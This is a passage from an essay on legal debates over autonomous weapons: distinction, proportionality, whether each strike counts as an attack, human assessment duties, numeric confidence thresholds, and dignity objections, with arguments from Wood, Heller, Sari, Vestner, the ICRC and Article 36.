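For conflicts in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood suggests holding fire until someone uses a weapon against soldiers or civilians. A cautious force would treat possible lookouts and people making suspicious telephone calls as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Much of the problem would then be recognising weapons and how people are using them. Some lawful targets would escape attack as a result. Wood's proposal avoids the hard judgments and does not show that a machine could make them.

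Heller's second reply is that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who are afraid, tired and biased. For centuries, fighters have pretended to surrender because the trick works on people. A machine with no fear of being killed could wait to see whether the man with his hands up reaches for his rifle. This is a good argument, but the evidence that machines recognise people's clothing and behaviour as well as soldiers do is weaker. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people. It still got one photograph in 19 wrong, and accuracy on product photographs is a poor guide to how well a system would recognise a muddy uniform.

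Better tests could settle much of this disagreement. Sari cites the lawyer Diego Mauri's remark that the objection about context is ultimately technological, so advances in machine learning may overcome it. That seems right about the toy guns, and machine learning has advanced a great deal since Human Rights Watch proposed the example in 2012. Mauri's remark less clearly answers Lieblich and Benvenisti, who could say that a more accurate machine still carries out decisions that people made before the situation arose. Heller's comparison with soldiers also depends on measurement, because nobody can show that machines exercise better judgment than people without a way to measure good judgment.

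### Requirements on weapons and requirements on attacks

Wood's main charge is that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard the law does not contain. A hand grenade cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, but the law places that duty on the person who throws it. Wood argues that distinction likewise governs how commanders use autonomous weapons and does not prohibit the whole category.

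Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work in the building, and an attack that killed up to 20 would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. It will kill all the soldiers and, on average, three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful and the bomb would be illegal, because the attacker has a less harmful alternative.

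The conclusion depends on treating the whole operation as a single attack on the command centre, in which the civilian deaths are incidental. The ICRC instead treats each engagement of a person or object as an attack. On that view, the drone attacks a cleaner holding a mop, which proportionality cannot justify. Sari notes that lawyers have not settled where an attack by an autonomous weapon begins and ends; on the narrowest view, every shot is a separate attack.

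The example is also unusually favourable to the weapon, because people have already verified the building and the bomb would have put every civilian inside it at risk anyway. Wood extends the reasoning to anti-tank weapons in an area with construction vehicles, where the mission might be important enough to justify the danger, but no verified building encloses the targets in that case. An excavator driver two kilometres from the nearest tank would have been safe from an ordinary bomb aimed at that tank, but not from a weapon that misclassifies the excavator as a tank.

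*Probability Hacking* makes a related argument about the model inside a weapon, warning against making distinction a development requirement. The paper says that such a requirement gives "a false sense" of respecting the law and might even lead a legal department to stop a useful project. It recommends that developers work from a scenario that specifies the legal basis for using force, the type of conflict, the surroundings and the likely effect on critical infrastructure.

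A model on its own neither complies with the principle of distinction nor breaches it, which is a reason to write the context into the requirement, as in "mistakes no more than 1 light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone, within five kilometres of this base, in daylight". If developers wait until deployment to consider distinction, they will already have chosen the labels and training data. The paper says that a commander cannot review the model's outputs in real time and has to be able to trust them blindly, which makes testing before deployment more important.

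### Assessments that only people may make

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but argues that the status of a person or object can depend on context and values that a generalised target profile cannot capture.

Sari replies that verification does not divide neatly into technical and legal tasks. A machine that matches a signal against a stored profile to a set level of confidence already does part of what Article 57 requires. On Sari's account, people decide that hostile air-defence radars, as a category, are military objectives, and the machine then finds individual radars that belong to it. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not specify what instruments they may use to carry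 it out.

Another lawyer, Damian Copeland, argues that words such as "doubt" presuppose a human mind. Sari answers that the doubt rule prescribes what must happen when the information is too weak, and that a machine complies if it holds fire when its confidence is below a suitable level. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the programming. An error rate is central to that question because it helps show whether the machine meets the standard the law sets for people.

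Some critics mean something different by delegation. Sari cites Sadjad Soltanzadeh, who thinks respect for legal norms logically cannot be delegated, however capable the machine. A speed limiter can keep a lorry below the limit, but only the driver can obey the law. The analogy helps both sides, because only the driver can take the law seriously, but fitting a reliable limiter is one way to do so.

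The UN chair's draft of 5 June 2026 called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", but this did not resolve the issue. Sari points out that the phrase could mean that a person must make every assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

Wood and Heller avoid the dispute by denying that machines decide anything. In their view, an autonomous weapon carries out its programming, much as a guided missile does, so the people who program and launch it make the decision. The ICRC also reserves the legal decision to people, but it goes further and requires the user to assess every possible strike in advance. Wood treats the error rate as information that helps a commander decide whether to launch. Under the ICRC's requirement, even a low rate would not excuse a commander who launched the weapon into a place where its possible strikes were too varied to assess.

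Learning systems make it harder to separate characterising a category from finding its members. People can check a library of radar signals entry by entry, but if they approve "self-propelled artillery" as a learned category, the network derives the boundary from examples. That boundary might include a tracked excavator with its arm raised, although nobody decided that excavators were military objectives. Testers may discover this if the network stays fixed. If the system adjusts its own profiles or required confidence after launch, the boundary can change again, and the measured error rate then describes a category the weapon no longer uses. Sari's division of labour is convincing only while people can examine the borderline cases and the boundary stays as they approved it.

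### When numbers become rules

Another objection is that expressing a legal standard as a number changes it. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, predicts this change but does not condemn it. The current standard is what a reasonable commander would do in good faith. Software requires a more exact standard, so a force might define "doubt" as anything below 80% certainty. Vestner treats 50% as the lowest possible threshold.

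Vestner expects other open standards to be turned into fixed definitions too. Software might infer direct participation in hostilities from set patterns of behaviour, or classify whether a wounded soldier can no longer fight from visible signs alone, without considering intention. These definitions could then spread to decisions that people make without AI, because an organisation finds it simpler to use one set throughout.

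Analysts may come to treat a threshold meant to prevent attacks as permission to attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, a vehicle scores 0.81, and a second drone could take a closer look in two minutes. An analyst who does so will skip the closer look. The score may satisfy the doubt rule, but the duty to do everything feasible still requires that look unless there is a good reason not to wait.

One of Vestner's own examples has a similar problem. A force might class a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with military needs. But a warning with a 10% chance of saving a family of ten would save one life on average. Whether that justifies a delay depends on how many people are at risk and how much harm the delay would do, and a limit on the success rate leaves out the number of people.

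Defenders of numbers can reply that commanders already apply a threshold, even if an unwritten one, when they attack in some uncertain cases and hold back in others. Armed forces also use software to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. Vestner describes an American program that predicts what kinds of people are in an area from the types of vehicles there. An unstated feeling of confidence is hard to examine, but a lawyer can ask why a written threshold is 80% and not 95%, and a statistician can check the calibration of the scores.

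This reply is persuasive only if someone independent can see the number. The reported allowance for civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants in Gaza worked as a permission inside the army, and outsiders could challenge it only after officers had spoken to journalists. Vestner thinks shared figures could make the law clearer, but also that states may avoid agreeing on them to keep their freedom of action. A force could reduce the risk that a threshold is treated as permission by stating that no score alone justifies an attack, and by recording each time staff skipped an available check on a target above the threshold.

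### Targeting people at any accuracy

Some opponents object to using AI to target people, however accurate the system is. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, write for the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the rule on weapons reviews. They object to systems that treat people en masse "as objects to be processed". They want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist, and individuals to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. In their view, the law depends on moments when a morally engaged person makes a decision.

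Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He wrote that letting a machine determine whether to use force against someone may amount to treating that person as an object. This objection applies to the correct detections in the confusion matrix as well as the false alarms, because on this view a weapon that recognised every enemy fighter and never attacked a civilian would still wrong the fighters.

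Heller responds that the objection would condemn much of modern warfare. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not see its victims as individuals, and neither do gunners firing at radar coordinates. Many American drone strikes have targeted unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern. The victim of a missile cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Heller also points out that the objection would rule out a weapon even if it killed far fewer civilians. Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong argument for using them.

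These comparisons are a problem for anyone who accepts drone strikes based on patterns of behaviour but rejects autonomous weapons. They are less of a problem for people who reject both. Guyot and Moyes are fairly consistent here, since they also oppose software that recommends people as targets and leaves the final decision to an officer. Heller concedes that nobody can rebut someone who considers avoiding dehumanisation more important than avoiding mistaken deaths.

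The ICRC proposes a similar policy for different reasons. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on the risk of unlawful attacks, which better recognition could reduce. But the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police might use such weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It further warns that armed groups or criminals could acquire them. Better recognition might make that last danger worse, because a drone that finds people reliably is also more useful to armed groups and criminals.

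### What the parties disagree about

Suppose an independent laboratory showed that a weapon mistook 1 civilian in a million for a fighter under realistic wartime conditions, and recognised surrender just as reliably. Critics who said machines could never do this would be wrong. Wood and Heller could approve many more uses of the weapon, and Sari could accept its verification where people could not feasibly do better. But Lieblich and Benvenisti could still say that it exercised no discretion. The ICRC could still ask how anyone had assessed the possible strikes in advance, and Guyot and Moyes would still object to processing people as data.

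If the tests showed that soldiers were better at every task, Heller's case for replacing them would fail, at least for now. Wood's argument would partly hold, because a drone that performs worse than a soldier may still kill fewer civilians than a bomb.

The parties therefore disagree about accuracy less than their arguments often suggest. They disagree about whether the attack is the whole launch or each strike, which determines whether expected misidentifications can count as incidental harm. They also disagree about whether a person must judge each target or may instead be accountable for a system that does. States could settle both questions by treaty, but not by testing classifiers.

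Heller thinks that saving more civilians would justify letting machines select people to kill, while the strictest defenders of human dignity disagree. A treaty could impose one answer without showing that the other is wrong.
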